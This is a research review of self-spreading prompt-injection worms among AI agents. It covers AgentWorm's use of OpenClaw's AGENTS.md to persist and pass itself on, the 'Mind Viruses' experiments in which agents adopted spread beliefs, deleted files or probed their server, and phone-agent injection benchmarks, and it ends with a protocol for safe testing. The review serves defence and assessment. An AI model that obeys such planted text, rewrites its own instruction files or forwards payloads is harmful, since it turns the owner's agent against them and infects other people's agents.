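Some steps of the same attack would be easier in a chat app, and others would be harder. Nobody has measured the difference, so the comparison below is inferred from how the two kinds of service work.

The worm's length probably makes it easier to notice in chat than in email. The instructions in the later Morris II test run to about 120 words, and the output adds a normal reply and a list of stolen details. That is long but plausible for an email, but a person reading a chat would notice it immediately among messages of a dozen words. A shorter payload would be harder to notice but would leave less room for instructions.

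Quoted history also makes it easier for a worm to spread through email than through chat. Many email programs include the earlier messages below a reply or forwarded email, so a user who forwards a long thread to a colleague may send the payload along without the assistant copying anything. Chat apps usually quote one message at a time, often shortened on the screen, and a person who joins a conversation doesn't necessarily see earlier messages. The payload is more likely to stay in the chat where it arrived until an agent deliberately copies or forwards it.

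The agents also find old text differently. The Morris II assistant searches a store of all the user's correspondence, so it can retrieve an attacker's email while answering Tom. A phone agent that opens Tom's chat mostly sees Tom's messages, unless it goes through several chats in one task or shares context between them, as OpenClaw does by default. If a phone agent opens the infected chat soon after the message arrives, it doesn't have to search for the payload, because the latest messages are already on the screen. It may also be reading only a few messages, and the first Morris II models copied the payload most reliably when the context was short.

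The stored-email worm reaches new people because the assistant answers whoever writes next. In one-to-one chats, an agent that only replies can spread a prompt this way only if it carries text from one chat into another. A group chat works more like an email with many people copied in. An agent that can start conversations can choose whom to message, as LLaVA could in the image test, but from the user's whole contact list instead of the people in eight emails.

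## Spread between agents connected to chat channels

In experiments, chat-connected agents have come closer than phone agents to carrying a message worm. Most of the studies attack OpenClaw or a simplified copy of it. OpenClaw is open-source software that can read and send its owner's messages, run commands, fetch web pages and change files on the owner's computer or server. Owners extend it with add-on packages called skills, often from a public marketplace, ClawHub. Zhang and colleagues report more than 40,000 active OpenClaw agents.

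Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) describes injections that pass from one model to another within a group of agents that work together. OpenClaw agents often belong to different people and meet in group chats, so a worm among them would spread from one owner's agent to another's.

### Instruction files that load at every start

OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in plain text files, which the agent can edit. AGENTS.md lists steps for the start of every session and rules for group chats. SOUL.md describes the agent's character and limits. When a session starts, OpenClaw copies these files into the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before any messages) without checking who wrote them.

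A stranger's message in a group chat can gain authority if the agent follows it and saves it in AGENTS.md. In the next session, the model receives the same text as though the owner had written it.

AgentWorm's payload gets the agent to save instructions in two parts of AGENTS.md. The instruction in the start-up steps makes the agent run the attacker's command whenever a session begins, and the one in the group-chat rules makes it send the payload to newcomers.

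### The AgentWorm trials

In each trial, the researchers paired a clean agent with one they had infected by hand. The infected agent could send a link to a web page, recommend a skill from ClawHub or type the instructions straight into the chat. The researchers tested each route with three harmful commands: collecting information about the computer, using up its resources, and fetching new orders from a web address. They counted a trial as a success only if the clean agent saved the payload, carried out the command after a restart and then tried to pass the payload to a newcomer.

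The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. It succeeded most often when delivered through a skill, at 82%. Installing a skill normally involves following its set-up instructions, so a request to change the agent's settings looks less out of place in those instructions than in a chat message.

The 63% figure slightly understates how often agents spread the worm, because it excludes trials in which the agent passed the payload on but failed to carry out the harmful command. In the four models that the researchers also used to test defences, 65% of trials met all three conditions, but the agent sent the payload on in 76%.

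Other features of the trials also made it easier for the worm to spread. In the study's first version, the infected agent had up to three attempts at each target, with up to four turns of conversation in each attempt. The simulated chat lacked the usual messages from people and other agents, which would push the payload up the conversation and might include someone asking what was going on. Zhang and colleagues expect spread in real channels to be slower and less reliable.

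Their numbers changed a good deal between versions. The first, released in March 2026, called the worm ClawWorm.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 180 | 2,250 |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Overall success | 85% | 63% |
| Chains tested with retyped text | 5 | 30 |
| Success at each hop in those chains | 91% | 74% |
| Average length, out of five hops | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The first version used only one model, MiniMax M2.5. That model's success rate on the skill route fell only from 95% to 91% between versions, so the lower overall figure probably reflects the other models. In the first version, all 166 agents that saved the payload went on to spread it. In the four-model results, 79% saved it and 76% sent it on, so saving still nearly always led to sending. Both sets of figures come from OpenClaw running particular models, and the later set is better to quote.

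### Why retyped text gets weaker

A retyped payload weakens along the chain because each agent sees only the previous agent's version and can't restore what it left out. In the first version of the study, the early messages presented the change as a directive from a coordinator. From the third hop onwards, the messages presented it more as a suggestion from a fellow agent, and the steps for changing the settings were vague or missing. All ten attempts at the first two hops worked, compared with ten of the twelve later ones. These numbers are too small to show a precise rate of decline, but they are consistent with the shorter chains that the researchers found in additional runs.

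Retyping does have one advantage for an attacker. The copies differ, so a filter that searches for the exact original text will miss many of them.

### Written rules and the sandbox

Zhang and colleagues took three sets of security rules from advice that OpenClaw users give one another and added them to the agents' files. The mildest set requires the agent to be careful with links and outside commands. The next also requires it to treat web pages, documents and other people's messages as data rather than instructions. The strictest also forbids it from changing its own settings files on instructions from a message, web page or skill. Each figure for a single route under one set of rules comes from 60 trials. The figures without added rules come from the main experiment and cover the same four models.

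| Route | No added rules | General caution | Outside text is data | Settings files protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Typed instructions | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

The strictest rules cut the worm's success rate by almost half, but it still succeeded in more than a third of trials. Once the payload is in AGENTS.md, the model receives the owner's rule and the attacker's instructions with equal authority. In the researchers' logs, the model often followed whichever gave more concrete steps. The rise from 65% to 75% on the skill route may be chance, given the number of trials.

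OpenClaw also has controls that don't rely on the model's judgement, including one that limits or disables the commands an agent can run. This control blocked the harmful command every time, but 75% of the agents still saved the payload and 70% still sent it on. Zhang and colleagues call these agents asymptomatic carriers. Their owners might see nothing wrong while the agents infect other people's agents.

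The other control is a sandbox, a sealed environment that discards the agent's file changes when the session ends. AgentWorm failed in every trial with the sandbox on, because the altered AGENTS.md never reached the real disk and the next session started without the changes.

The trials tested only AgentWorm, which needs the saved file, so they don't show that a sandbox stops message worms in general. A simpler payload might have the agent forward the text immediately, before the session ends. An agent that is allowed to send messages from inside a sandbox could still do that.

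Hardly anyone seems to have turned these controls on. In April 2026 the researchers collected OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. None of the 36 backups of personal set-ups or 14 active deployments used the sandbox or restricted the agent's commands. Twenty-nine of the backups required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't block harmful messages in chats the agent already reads. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and 14 deployments is a small sample.

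Inconvenience may partly explain this. One owner, who complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, went back to an earlier version of OpenClaw.

### The same worm on Hermes Agent

To test whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw, the researchers adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a program from Nous Research that also connects to messaging services and keeps instruction files. They ran 20 trials of each of the three harmful commands, using MiniMax M2.5 and the skill route. The worm succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same model and route on OpenClaw.

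Two features of Hermes hindered the worm. A scanner checks each skill before installation. It blocked all the original packages but let through versions that the researchers had altered. Hermes also loads only a short description of each skill at the start and reads the rest when a conversation needs it, so an infected agent may not run the attacker's instructions for some time.

The scanner looked for suspicious commands. In every trial, it let through the part of the payload that tells an agent to pass it on, because that part is written in ordinary language. Other malware scanners may have the same weakness, since a message can spread without containing anything that looks like program code.

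The comparison leaves out the web route because Hermes blocks addresses on private networks, and the researchers had put their test pages on one.

### From one agent program to another

The design of AgentWorm relied on knowing where OpenClaw keeps its instructions. A study that Zha and Wang released in May 2026 automates the search for such locations. Their tool searches an agent program's source code for places where the program reads a file, then traces the contents through the code to see whether they reach the model's input. A file is useful for spreading a worm if the agent can write to it and the program later feeds it back to the model.

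The tool found 31 such files in three open-source agent programs, which the paper leaves unnamed while their developers work on fixes. The programs load 26 of the files as part of the user's turn and five as part of the system prompt. Agents obeyed planted text more often when it came in the user's turn. This is a little surprising, since developers generally put their most authoritative instructions in the system prompt. Zha and Wang attribute it to models treating the user's turn as an order to carry out now and the system prompt more as background. They describe the rates only as "high" and "lower" and have put off publishing measurements for each file, so readers can't tell how large the difference is.

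They then ran a worm through the programs. It made three hops between different programs without being adapted to each one, and with no human action after the first message. Infected agents also leaked files from their workspaces, and an agent with few permissions got a more powerful one to act for it.

This matters for phones because contacts will often use different agents. A conventional worm written for one operating system usually can't run on another, but a text payload needs only a model that reads and follows it. Having a mixture of agents may still slow a worm down if some of the models refuse. Three successful hops show that the crossing is possible and say little about how often it would happen. (The study also proposes a defence that limits what an agent can do after reading outside text.)

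### Mind viruses

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic studied a looser kind of payload. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. They contrast this with Morris II and *Prompt Infection*, in which, by their account, a shared memory stores and copies the text. In their own experiments, one agent has to convince another in conversation.

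A language model wrote and repeatedly revised the payloads, and the ones that spread best were kept. The results therefore show what a patient attacker could achieve, rather than how well a typical first attempt would spread.

#### A team of coding agents

The first experiment put six agents on a shared programming project. One had instructions to spread a belief and could only message the others. Some beliefs were harmless, such as a love of whales, while others were hostile, such as the view that AI systems should dominate humans. After 30 turns, the researchers checked whether each agent's memory file contained arguments for the belief.

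The whale payload spread easily among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began planning software to translate whale calls. The AI-supremacy payload took hold in Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not in Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents abandoned the project and wrote files to preserve the belief. In one of 20 trials, an agent probed the settings of the cloud server it was running on.

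In this arrangement the infected agent could message everyone directly, so the belief could reach the whole team without another agent passing it on. When the researchers allowed it to contact only one colleague, who was connected to all the rest, adoption was low, and that colleague usually failed to pass the belief on. The second result is more informative about worms, because a worm has to spread beyond the people the attacker can reach.

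#### A chain of strangers

The second experiment tested longer chains, using agents modelled on OpenClaw. Two agents had ten turns each to exchange messages and edit files. The researchers then wiped the conversation, leaving only the files, and paired the infected agents with new partners.

Here, each of four payloads was written to make the agent take a different action: saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, tampering with a record of code changes, deleting the user's files, or running an installation script from an unknown source. After enough revision, all four spread among both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash agents. A payload for stealing secrets had some success with Gemini agents but never spread among Haiku agents.

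Where an infected agent saved the payload strongly affected whether it passed the payload on. SOUL.md goes into the system prompt every time the agent starts, but the agent has to open other files itself.

| Where the infected agent kept the payload | Share of infected agents | It infected the next agent | It failed to pass the payload on | The next agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, placed there by the researchers | First agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
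| SOUL.md, saved by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had saved the payload elsewhere often overlooked or ignored it after the wipe. Most of these agents never seriously tried to infect their partners, so their failure to spread it wasn't due to especially resistant partners. This fits Zha and Wang's results, even though they found the system prompt to be the weaker position. All the files they compared enter the model's input automatically, which seems to matter more than their exact position.

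Success rates stayed roughly level after a small drop at the second hop, mainly because the agents usually copied these payloads word for word. Chains carrying beliefs continued for up to ten hops, but their content changed more and often drifted from the original. One payload about American dominance turned into a note about how agents depend on the hardware and operating system they run on, so the later agents were no longer spreading the message the attacker wanted.

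A long chain in this experiment is weak evidence that a payload spreads reliably. At each hop the researchers ran a batch of meetings, typically 20 when they were checking a finished payload, and continued from any that succeeded, so one success was enough to keep the chain going. With only one meeting per hop and a 55% chance of success each time, a payload would get through five hops about 5% of the time. A real worm could also send many copies at once, but only if its host was in contact with that many suitable agents.

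#### Models and tasks

Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. Even when the researchers put the payload in its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was blank. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku, a smaller model. GPT-5.4 and Haiku had both resisted the AI-supremacy belief, so a model that refuses an openly hostile message may still spread one that looks like routine maintenance.

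Agents with a blank SOUL.md were easier to infect, while those with programming tasks were less likely to pass the payload on. The tasks seem to have distracted infected agents, which would wake up, find their project files and work on those instead. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced infection, because they trusted the messages less.

### A one-paragraph warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' SOUL.md warning that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. The paragraph instructs the agent to refuse such requests and help stop them.

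The warning stopped the action payloads completely. Many of the warned agents got the infected agent to clean its own file. The researchers then tried to evolve payloads that could overcome the warning, testing more than 150 over 15 generations on Haiku, and none travelled further than one hop. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but did not pass the message on.

The rules in the AgentWorm study left the worm succeeding 37% of the time. One paragraph worked much better, most likely because none of those rules covers requests to pass a message on. Under the rules, the agent should be suspicious of commands, outside content and changes to its settings, but a payload can look legitimate on all of those counts. The request to spread is harder to hide, because the agents in these experiments stopped spreading payloads that lacked one.

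The two studies also used different models and payloads, and a recommended skill may get past an agent that would be suspicious of a chat message. A direct test would be to give OpenClaw agents this paragraph and repeat the AgentWorm trials. Until somebody does that, "near-total immunity" fairly describes the result for the agents in this experiment, but applying it to other agents is an optimistic guess.

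A phone agent would also need a more careful version of the warning, because people often send messages such as "dinner is at eight now, tell the others". An agent that treated every such request as a worm would be annoying to use, and its owner might well remove the warning.

### Injections on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the closest thing to a natural experiment on this kind of spread. At its peak it had tens of thousands of active agents, many running OpenClaw, and anyone could post instructions for the others to read.

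Reportedly, 2.6% of a sample of Moltbook posts contained prompt injections. Even if accurate, this figure measures only how often someone posted an injection. One person running a few automated accounts can produce thousands of such posts without any other agent obeying them. Showing spread would require finding agents that read an injection and posted working copies that caused other agents to do the same.

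Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading posts in a collection of 1.4 million posts dated up to 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts, and filtered these with keywords and then a model. Roughly 2,000 posts, or around 0.3% of the 700,000, seemed designed to spread themselves, and they came from about 400 accounts. This percentage isn't comparable with the 2.6%, which counts injections in general.

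They then looked for copies of those posts elsewhere on the site. The clearest case was a post with a request that agents write in a particular forum and add the same invitation to everything they posted afterwards. Seven accounts, posting at matching intervals, produced most of the copies. A few other agents also posted copies, so the text may have spread one step, but when the seven accounts stopped, the others soon stopped too. If those agents had been infecting others, the copies should have kept appearing.

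A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people, some of whom may have told their agents to take part. Fewer than ten posts containing its installation instructions came from other agents. The researchers conclude that probably no mind virus spread successfully on Moltbook. Their search relied on recognisable wording, so it could have missed a payload whose wording changed a lot as it spread.

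The attacks also had little success on a private imitation of Moltbook. Payloads produced by the earlier method failed because agents trusted public posts less and the reposted versions were too diluted to infect other agents. One payload spread moderately among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, but it relied partly on a conventional program that overwrote the agent's SOUL.md.

### What carries over to phone agents

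These results are hard to apply to phones mainly because they rely largely on an editable instruction file, and a phone agent may have nothing similar. AgentWorm can't persist without one, and the agents in the mind-virus chains rarely spread a payload that they had saved anywhere else. An old message stays available in a chat, but the agent has to open that chat again, and it will then see the text as someone else's writing. For a payload left in a chat, the 17% success rate for ordinary files is probably a better starting point than the 55% for SOUL.md, and may still be too high.

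Some phone agents, however, remember their users' preferences or accept standing instructions. If an agent can write to that memory while reading messages, and the memory loads with every task, it works much like SOUL.md. An assessor should test this by sending the agent a message that asks it to remember something harmless, then checking whether that information appears in an unrelated task the next day.

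A phone worm might not need to persist, because the agent could read a message and forward it to several contacts within a single task. It wouldn't matter if the agent then forgot it. None of these studies isolates that case. The coding team comes closest, because its agents could pass the belief on during the same session, but it usually failed to spread at the second hop. However, those payloads had to change what an agent cared about, which is a much larger demand than forwarding a message.

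The skill route, which gave the highest AgentWorm figures, has no obvious equivalent on a phone whose agent can't install add-ons. The results for typed instructions are more relevant, but they come from agents that don't have to work through a phone's screens to read or send a message. A phone agent is also usually busy with a task from its user. Such tasks distracted the infected agents in the mind-virus experiment, but helping a user with unread messages requires the agent to read the message carrying the payload.

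An OpenClaw agent that operates an Android phone through Google's ARTEMIS project would still have its instruction files and skills, so the AgentWorm results would apply to it far more directly than to Gemini.

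## Testing whether a phone agent will pass a message on

The evidence on phone agents comes from several Android studies, which measure how often agents follow planted instructions. They contain much less about whether the agents then message anyone.

### Following an instruction on the screen

One of the build-number tests by Deivasigamani and colleagues involved a chat app. The user asked the agent to summarise the latest message in Telegram, and a Chrome pop-up containing the instruction appeared on top. MobileRun looked up the build number in 10 of 20 trials with Gemma and in one of 20 with Qwen. The Telegram message itself was harmless, so this is evidence about pop-ups more than about messages.

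The only planted task that could involve sending something was in the doctored guide file, which a message can't reach. Deivasigamani and colleagues list sending messages as one of the goals future tests should cover.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, used an image model to write the attacker's text into 96 ordinary app screenshots, in places that users control, such as reviews, comments and chat bubbles. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots from ten apps, including 97 from WhatsApp and 99 from Telegram. Each of five models received a screenshot and a harmless goal and had to choose one action, such as a tap or a swipe.

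The models chose the attacker's action for 23% to 30% of the screenshots. The average was 21% for WhatsApp and 25% for Telegram, compared with 43% for Amazon. Guo and colleagues think the difference comes from the amount of user-written text on the screen, since a chat bubble gives an attacker less room than a product review.

These figures cover eleven kinds of action, most of them unrelated to messaging. Attacks meant to make a model type the attacker's text were among the least successful, but they were tested on only 47 screenshots because few had a text box. No model sent anything, since each test ended after one action. Guo and colleagues also had no corresponding results for the unaltered screenshots, so some of the apparent hijackings may be ordinary mistakes.

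### Sending a message nobody asked for

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 142 tasks for 13 Android apps. In each task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a reply to an email, and the agent meets an attacker's instruction in an email, text message, post, file or tool result while doing it. Six agents attempted every task once, continuing until they finished or got stuck. A program then checked whether the attacker had got the intended result, such as an email sent to the attacker's address.

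Messaging is a large part of this benchmark, with the email app appearing in 57 tasks and the text-message app in 33. The four agents running on general-purpose models followed instructions in emails and text messages at consistently high rates. Chen and colleagues suggest that a message addressed to the user seems to carry authority that agents rarely question.

Across all the tasks, when an agent reached the planted text, it did at least part of what the attacker wanted in 40% to 67% of runs, depending on the agent. Two of the paper's seven types of harm involve sending. One groups messages to the wrong person or channel with unwanted follows, uploads and changes to settings. The other covers spreading harmful material, such as phishing links, to other people. The paper gives results for each type only in a chart without exact figures. Apart from Gemini 3 Pro, the agents were generally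 less likely to spread harmful material than to do most of the other things attackers asked for.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the models' safety training catching openly harmful content. A worm's message might contain no such content, so the rate isn't very reassuring.

The overall rates also include runs in which the agent started the attacker's task but didn't finish it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the planted text in 120 runs, followed it at least partly in 57, and finished the task in 40, a third of the 120. The completion rate is more relevant for a worm, because an unsent draft can't reach another phone.

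The closest published case to a worm sending itself to another contact is in *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The user asks an agent running on GPT-4o to write to one WeChat contact. An instruction then appears on the screen, and the agent plans to open a different contact's chat and send the user's location there. In another demonstration, the agent emails the user's private information to the attacker.

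Ding and colleagues tested 40 planted instructions on Mobile-Agent-E, a research framework, using six models. GPT-4o included the instruction in its plan in 33 cases and carried it out in 30. Qwen-vl-max included it in its plan in 38 cases but managed to carry it out in only two. These totals mix messaging with note-taking and smart-home control, and the paper gives no separate rate for sending messages.

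The instructions also came from apps the researchers had built to show the text only when software, rather than a finger, tapped the screen. An attacker would first have to get such an app onto the phone, so the rates don't apply to a message from a stranger. GPT-4o and the other models are also old now.

None of these four studies reports an agent forwarding a complete copy of the text that hijacked it, or a second agent following such a copy. An assessor who needs to know whether a particular phone agent would do either has to test it.

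### Setting up a safe test

A working worm must not be able to escape the test. Chen and colleagues ran their agents on emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer, and ran the workplace chat and social media services on local servers. A tester can do the same with a private chat server where every account belongs to the test and the address books contain only those accounts. A firewall blocks all other traffic, except to the model company's servers if the agent uses a hosted model. No emulator is signed in to a real person's account.

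Some products work only with WhatsApp or another live service, which makes the test riskier. Using new accounts whose only contacts are each other reduces the risk, but an agent can still type a number that isn't in the address book. It is better to use a live service only if testing on a private server proves impossible, and then with the service's permission and a person watching who can cut the connection.

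Testers can also make the text useless outside the test. In it, they can ask the agent to send the message only to accounts whose names begin with a prefix that no real account uses. If several test accounts have that prefix, the agent still has to choose among them. As a further limit, testers can cap the number of copies the chat server delivers.

The text carries a random code, called a marker, in place of a damaging instruction. The tester changes the code for every chain. The server can then search for the code and show where each copy went.

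Using a harmless marker affects the result. In Ding and colleagues' trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned to follow 13 of the 16 harmless-looking instructions but only two of the 24 openly harmful ones. A marker test therefore measures how well something like a chain letter would spread, and probably overstates the spread of a message that openly demands bank details. It is still the right place to start because it tests the spreading on its own.

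#### Settings and comparison runs

The agents should run with the same settings that users have. If the product asks for approval before it sends a message, the tester leaves approval on and records each request. A script that approves every request imitates a careless user, which is worth testing, but those results should go in a separate column.

The user's request should also be realistic. Asking the agent to summarise the unread chats may give very different results from asking it to deal with them, so the test needs both requests. The chats should contain plenty of ordinary messages, which the simulated channel in the AgentWorm trials lacked. The tester can put the text in a new message in some chains and further up the conversation in others.

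Small changes to a product can affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at greater length before it acts. It followed the attacker's instructions at least partly in 58% of runs with thinking and 51% without. The tester should record the mode, version and date, and repeat the test after an update.

Leftovers from one trial can also affect the next. Deivasigamani and colleagues warn that recent searches, open settings pages and the agent's own memory may have made some of their later trials easier. The tester can avoid this by restoring every emulator from the same saved copy before each chain. Within a chain, the tester leaves the chats alone, because old messages left there are part of the test.

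Two comparison runs make the results easier to interpret. In one, the agent does the same task with no planted text, which shows how often it sends odd messages without an attack. In the other, the user directly asks the agent to forward a long message to a contact. If the agent can't do this, its failure to forward an attacker's message is little evidence that it resists prompt injection.

#### What to record

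A success rate alone doesn't show how far the agent got before an attack failed. When Deivasigamani and colleagues planted their instruction in a calendar event, Mobile-Use with Qwen completed it in none of five trials, a success rate of zero, but adopted it in three and took a step towards carrying it out in two.

| What happened | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| The message reached the account | The chat server's log |
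| The agent read it | The input to the model, or a screen recording if the product hides the input |
| The agent adopted the instruction | Its actions, supported by its written plan |
| The agent wrote a copy | The text in the message box |
| The agent sent the copy | The chat server's log |
| The copy works | What the next agent does after reading it |

The second row is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues used a language model to classify unclear runs, and a human expert agreed with it in 70 of 76 cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had seen the planted text. A record of the exact input to the agent's model would settle that.

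The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions because, as Deivasigamani and colleagues point out, the reasoning may be incomplete or may not reflect how the model decided. An agent that opens a new chat and starts typing the marker has adopted the instruction, regardless of what it wrote in its plan.

The last row avoids the Morris II experiments' reliance on exact copies.

#### Three agents in a row

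The tester sends the text to the first agent by hand. The first agent sends its copy to a second agent, which sends its own copy to a third. A final account with no agent receives whatever the third one sends.

A test needs at least three agents. The first reads text that a person prepared, the second reads the first agent's version of it, and the third reads the second agent's version. A test with only two agents can show the payload passing from one to the other, but not whether it survives to be passed on again.

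Each address book should include some accounts with no agent, as well as the account that sent the message, because an agent on a real phone could easily choose a recipient that doesn't help the message spread. A failure ends the chain, and the tester starts a new one from the beginning instead of continuing from whichever copies worked, as the mind-virus researchers did.

The chains should also mix products. Two products can be arranged in eight ways across a chain of three agents. Chains that use only one product show what could happen among its users. Mixed chains show whether a copy written by one model works on another, and whether a resistant agent in the middle is enough to stop it.

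The mix of agents tested should include ones that read the screen in different ways. The general-purpose agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked from screenshots, while MobileRun relies mainly on the accessibility tree. If a message runs off the bottom of the screen, one kind of agent might read all of it and the other only part.

### How results can mislead

#### A fixed text

A test with one fixed text can make an agent look safer than it is, because an attacker can keep revising the text, as OpenAI's GPT-Red does.

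*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for phone agents. The system runs the agent on a task in an emulator and records its route through the apps. It then picks a point on that route to plant text, and revises the text until it works or the system runs out of attempts. The researchers prepared 83 cases in 12 apps. In 44 of them the planted text is in ordinary content, such as an email or message, and in 39 it is in a fake dialog box inside an app. On three agent designs, the system's texts succeeded more often than those written by people, by a language model without examples, or by earlier automated methods.

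Recording the route matters because two agents may do the same task in different ways. One might open the chat list and see the planted message, while another searches for a contact by name and never sees it. A test that puts the message in a fixed place will record the second agent as safe without having tested how it responds to the message.

A fixed text is still useful for comparing two versions of the same product. But to claim that a product resists attack, the tester needs results from someone who has tried to adapt the text. The agent's developer is the obvious choice because it can do this in a closed environment and fix what it finds. A published report can give the number of attempts and the results without including the texts.

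Even if an agent never passes the message on in a long series of test runs, its rate of doing so may still be above zero. The lower the rate a tester wants to rule out, the more runs the test needs.

#### A weak agent

An agent that is bad at using a phone can look safe. In Chen and colleagues' study, MAI-UI-8B, a small model trained to operate screens, at least partly followed the attacker's instructions in 25% of all 142 tasks, compared with 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. But MAI-UI-8B never reached the planted text in 53 of the tasks. The paper excludes such runs for both agents, which raises the rates to 40% for MAI-UI-8B and 67% for Gemini 3 Pro.

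That correction is probably incomplete. A weak agent is likely to reach the text mainly in the easier tasks, so the two agents' remaining runs aren't fully comparable. The correction also doesn't account for an agent that reads the text, accepts it and then fails to carry it out, as Qwen-vl-max did in nearly all of Ding and colleagues' cases. An update that made it better at tapping the right buttons could make it much more dangerous, even if it were no easier to persuade.

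Being bad at the user's task doesn't always protect an agent, though. Chen and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.5, on the same 142 tasks without planted text. It completed 89, compared with 58 when the text was present. Most of the runs in which it followed the attacker were on tasks it would have failed anyway. The researchers suggest that a struggling agent may follow the attacker's instruction because it gives the agent something simple to do. Forwarding a message is simpler than many of the tasks people give phone agents, so a struggling agent might pass on a worm for the same reason.

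#### A single copy

If an agent sends one complete copy of the message, that shows it can pass the message on. It doesn't show that another agent would obey the copy, which now comes from a known contact and may be worded differently. Even if the first hop succeeds, later ones may fail.

Searching for the marker can also overstate how far the injection spreads. An agent might tell a contact that it received a strange message containing a certain code. The marker has then reached another phone, but the contact's agent has no instruction to follow.

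### Reading an invented result

The numbers below are invented. They describe 100 chains in which the first and third agents use model X and the second uses model Y. The second and third columns start with the number of complete copies that reached the second and third agents, respectively.

| Invented results | Agent 1 (model X) | Agent 2 (model Y) | Agent 3 (model X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the complete text | 100 | 30 | 6 |
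| Read it | 90 | 24 | 5 |
| Adopted the instruction | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Sent a message with the marker | 45 | 10 | 2 |
| Message still asked to be passed on | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Message went to the next account in the chain | 30 | 6 | 1 |

The attack hijacked the first agent in 60% of chains, but a person sent the text to that agent, so this figure doesn't measure spread between agents. The payload made one hop in the 12 chains where the second agent adopted it, and a second hop in the three of those where the third agent did too.

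The first column shows what stopped most of the chains. Fifteen of the first agents adopted the instruction but sent nothing. Suppose the logs show that an approval request stopped 11 of them and that the other four pressed the wrong button. Those 11 would be safe only if their users read the approval requests carefully, and the other four might send the message after an update. Another nine agents sent the marker but left out the request to pass it on, so a tester who searched only for the marker would have counted 45 working copies instead of 36.

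Another six agents sent a working copy to an account other than the next one in the chain. On real phones, many more copies could be lost this way, because most contacts may not have an agent that reads their messages.

After reading the instruction, the second agent adopted it half the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for the first. Model Y may be harder to persuade, or the first agent's copies may have been less persuasive than the original. The table doesn't show which, but testers can find out by running chains that start with model Y. If Y adopts the tester's original text about half the time, the difference probably comes from the model, while a rate of two-thirds would make the copying the more likely cause.

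The third agent adopted the instruction in three of five trials, but five trials are too few to say much about how often this happens. The tester could run more chains, or save the second agent's working copies of the instruction and give each one to several fresh third agents. Reusing saved copies takes less work but measures only the last part of the chain, so the tester should report those runs separately.

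Each agent in this test could pass the text to only one other agent, so the fall in copies from 30 to six to one doesn't mean the worm would soon die out. On a real phone, the same agent might have dozens of contacts who use agents, or belong to a group where one message reaches them all.

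## Earlier worms that spread through contact lists

Worms have spread through people's contact lists without AI agents for more than twenty years. They are the best real-world evidence of how far a worm can spread this way, though most relied on a person to open something. Mannan and van Oorschot (2005), in *On Instant Messaging Worms, Analysis and Countermeasures*, count a program as a worm whether or not people help it spread, which is broader than Zhou and Freeman's definition.

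### Instant-messaging worms

In the early 2000s, people chatted from their computers through services such as MSN Messenger and AOL Instant Messenger. When somebody started a conversation with a user infected by the Choke worm of June 2001, the worm sent that person a text and an invitation to download a file containing it. Bropia and Kelvir, from early 2005, sent a file or a link to every contact who was online, without waiting for a conversation to start.

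The recipient usually had to accept the file or open the link, so the worms' creators tried to make the messages convincing. One version of Kelvir wrote in the language the computer was set to, if it was one of the ten the worm supported. Another sent scripted small talk before its link, according to the security site Securelist.

Mannan and van Oorschot call the contact list an "instant hit-list". Worms that tried random internet addresses wasted many attempts on unused ones. A list of online contacts contained real people who were probably at their computers, and nearly all of them used the same program on Windows. The contacts of someone with a phone agent will be a more mixed group, and many won't have an agent.

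There are few good figures for how far these worms spread. eWeek's *Instant Messaging* (2005) reported that Akonix Systems, which sold security software for instant messaging, counted 25 major attacks in one quarter of 2005, compared with five a year earlier. This count doesn't show how many people each attack reached. In a Symantec simulation where each user had three unique contacts, a worm spread to 500,000 machines in about 30 seconds. That leaves hardly any time for people to read messages and accept files, so the figure is plausible only for a worm that needs no click.

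In February 2005, Microsoft fixed a flaw in how MSN Messenger handled pictures that could have let a worm spread without any action by the recipient. It then blocked logins from old versions of the program. That April, Reuters responded to an actual worm by taking its messaging service offline for several hours. Both companies could cut users off because every user had to connect through their servers.

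Mannan and van Oorschot suggested a less drastic remedy, which was to slow down or check only messages with links or files. This would bother few people, since users of one chat service sent one file for every 181 text messages. That remedy wouldn't help much against prompt injection, because the payload can be ordinary text.

### The market-share threshold

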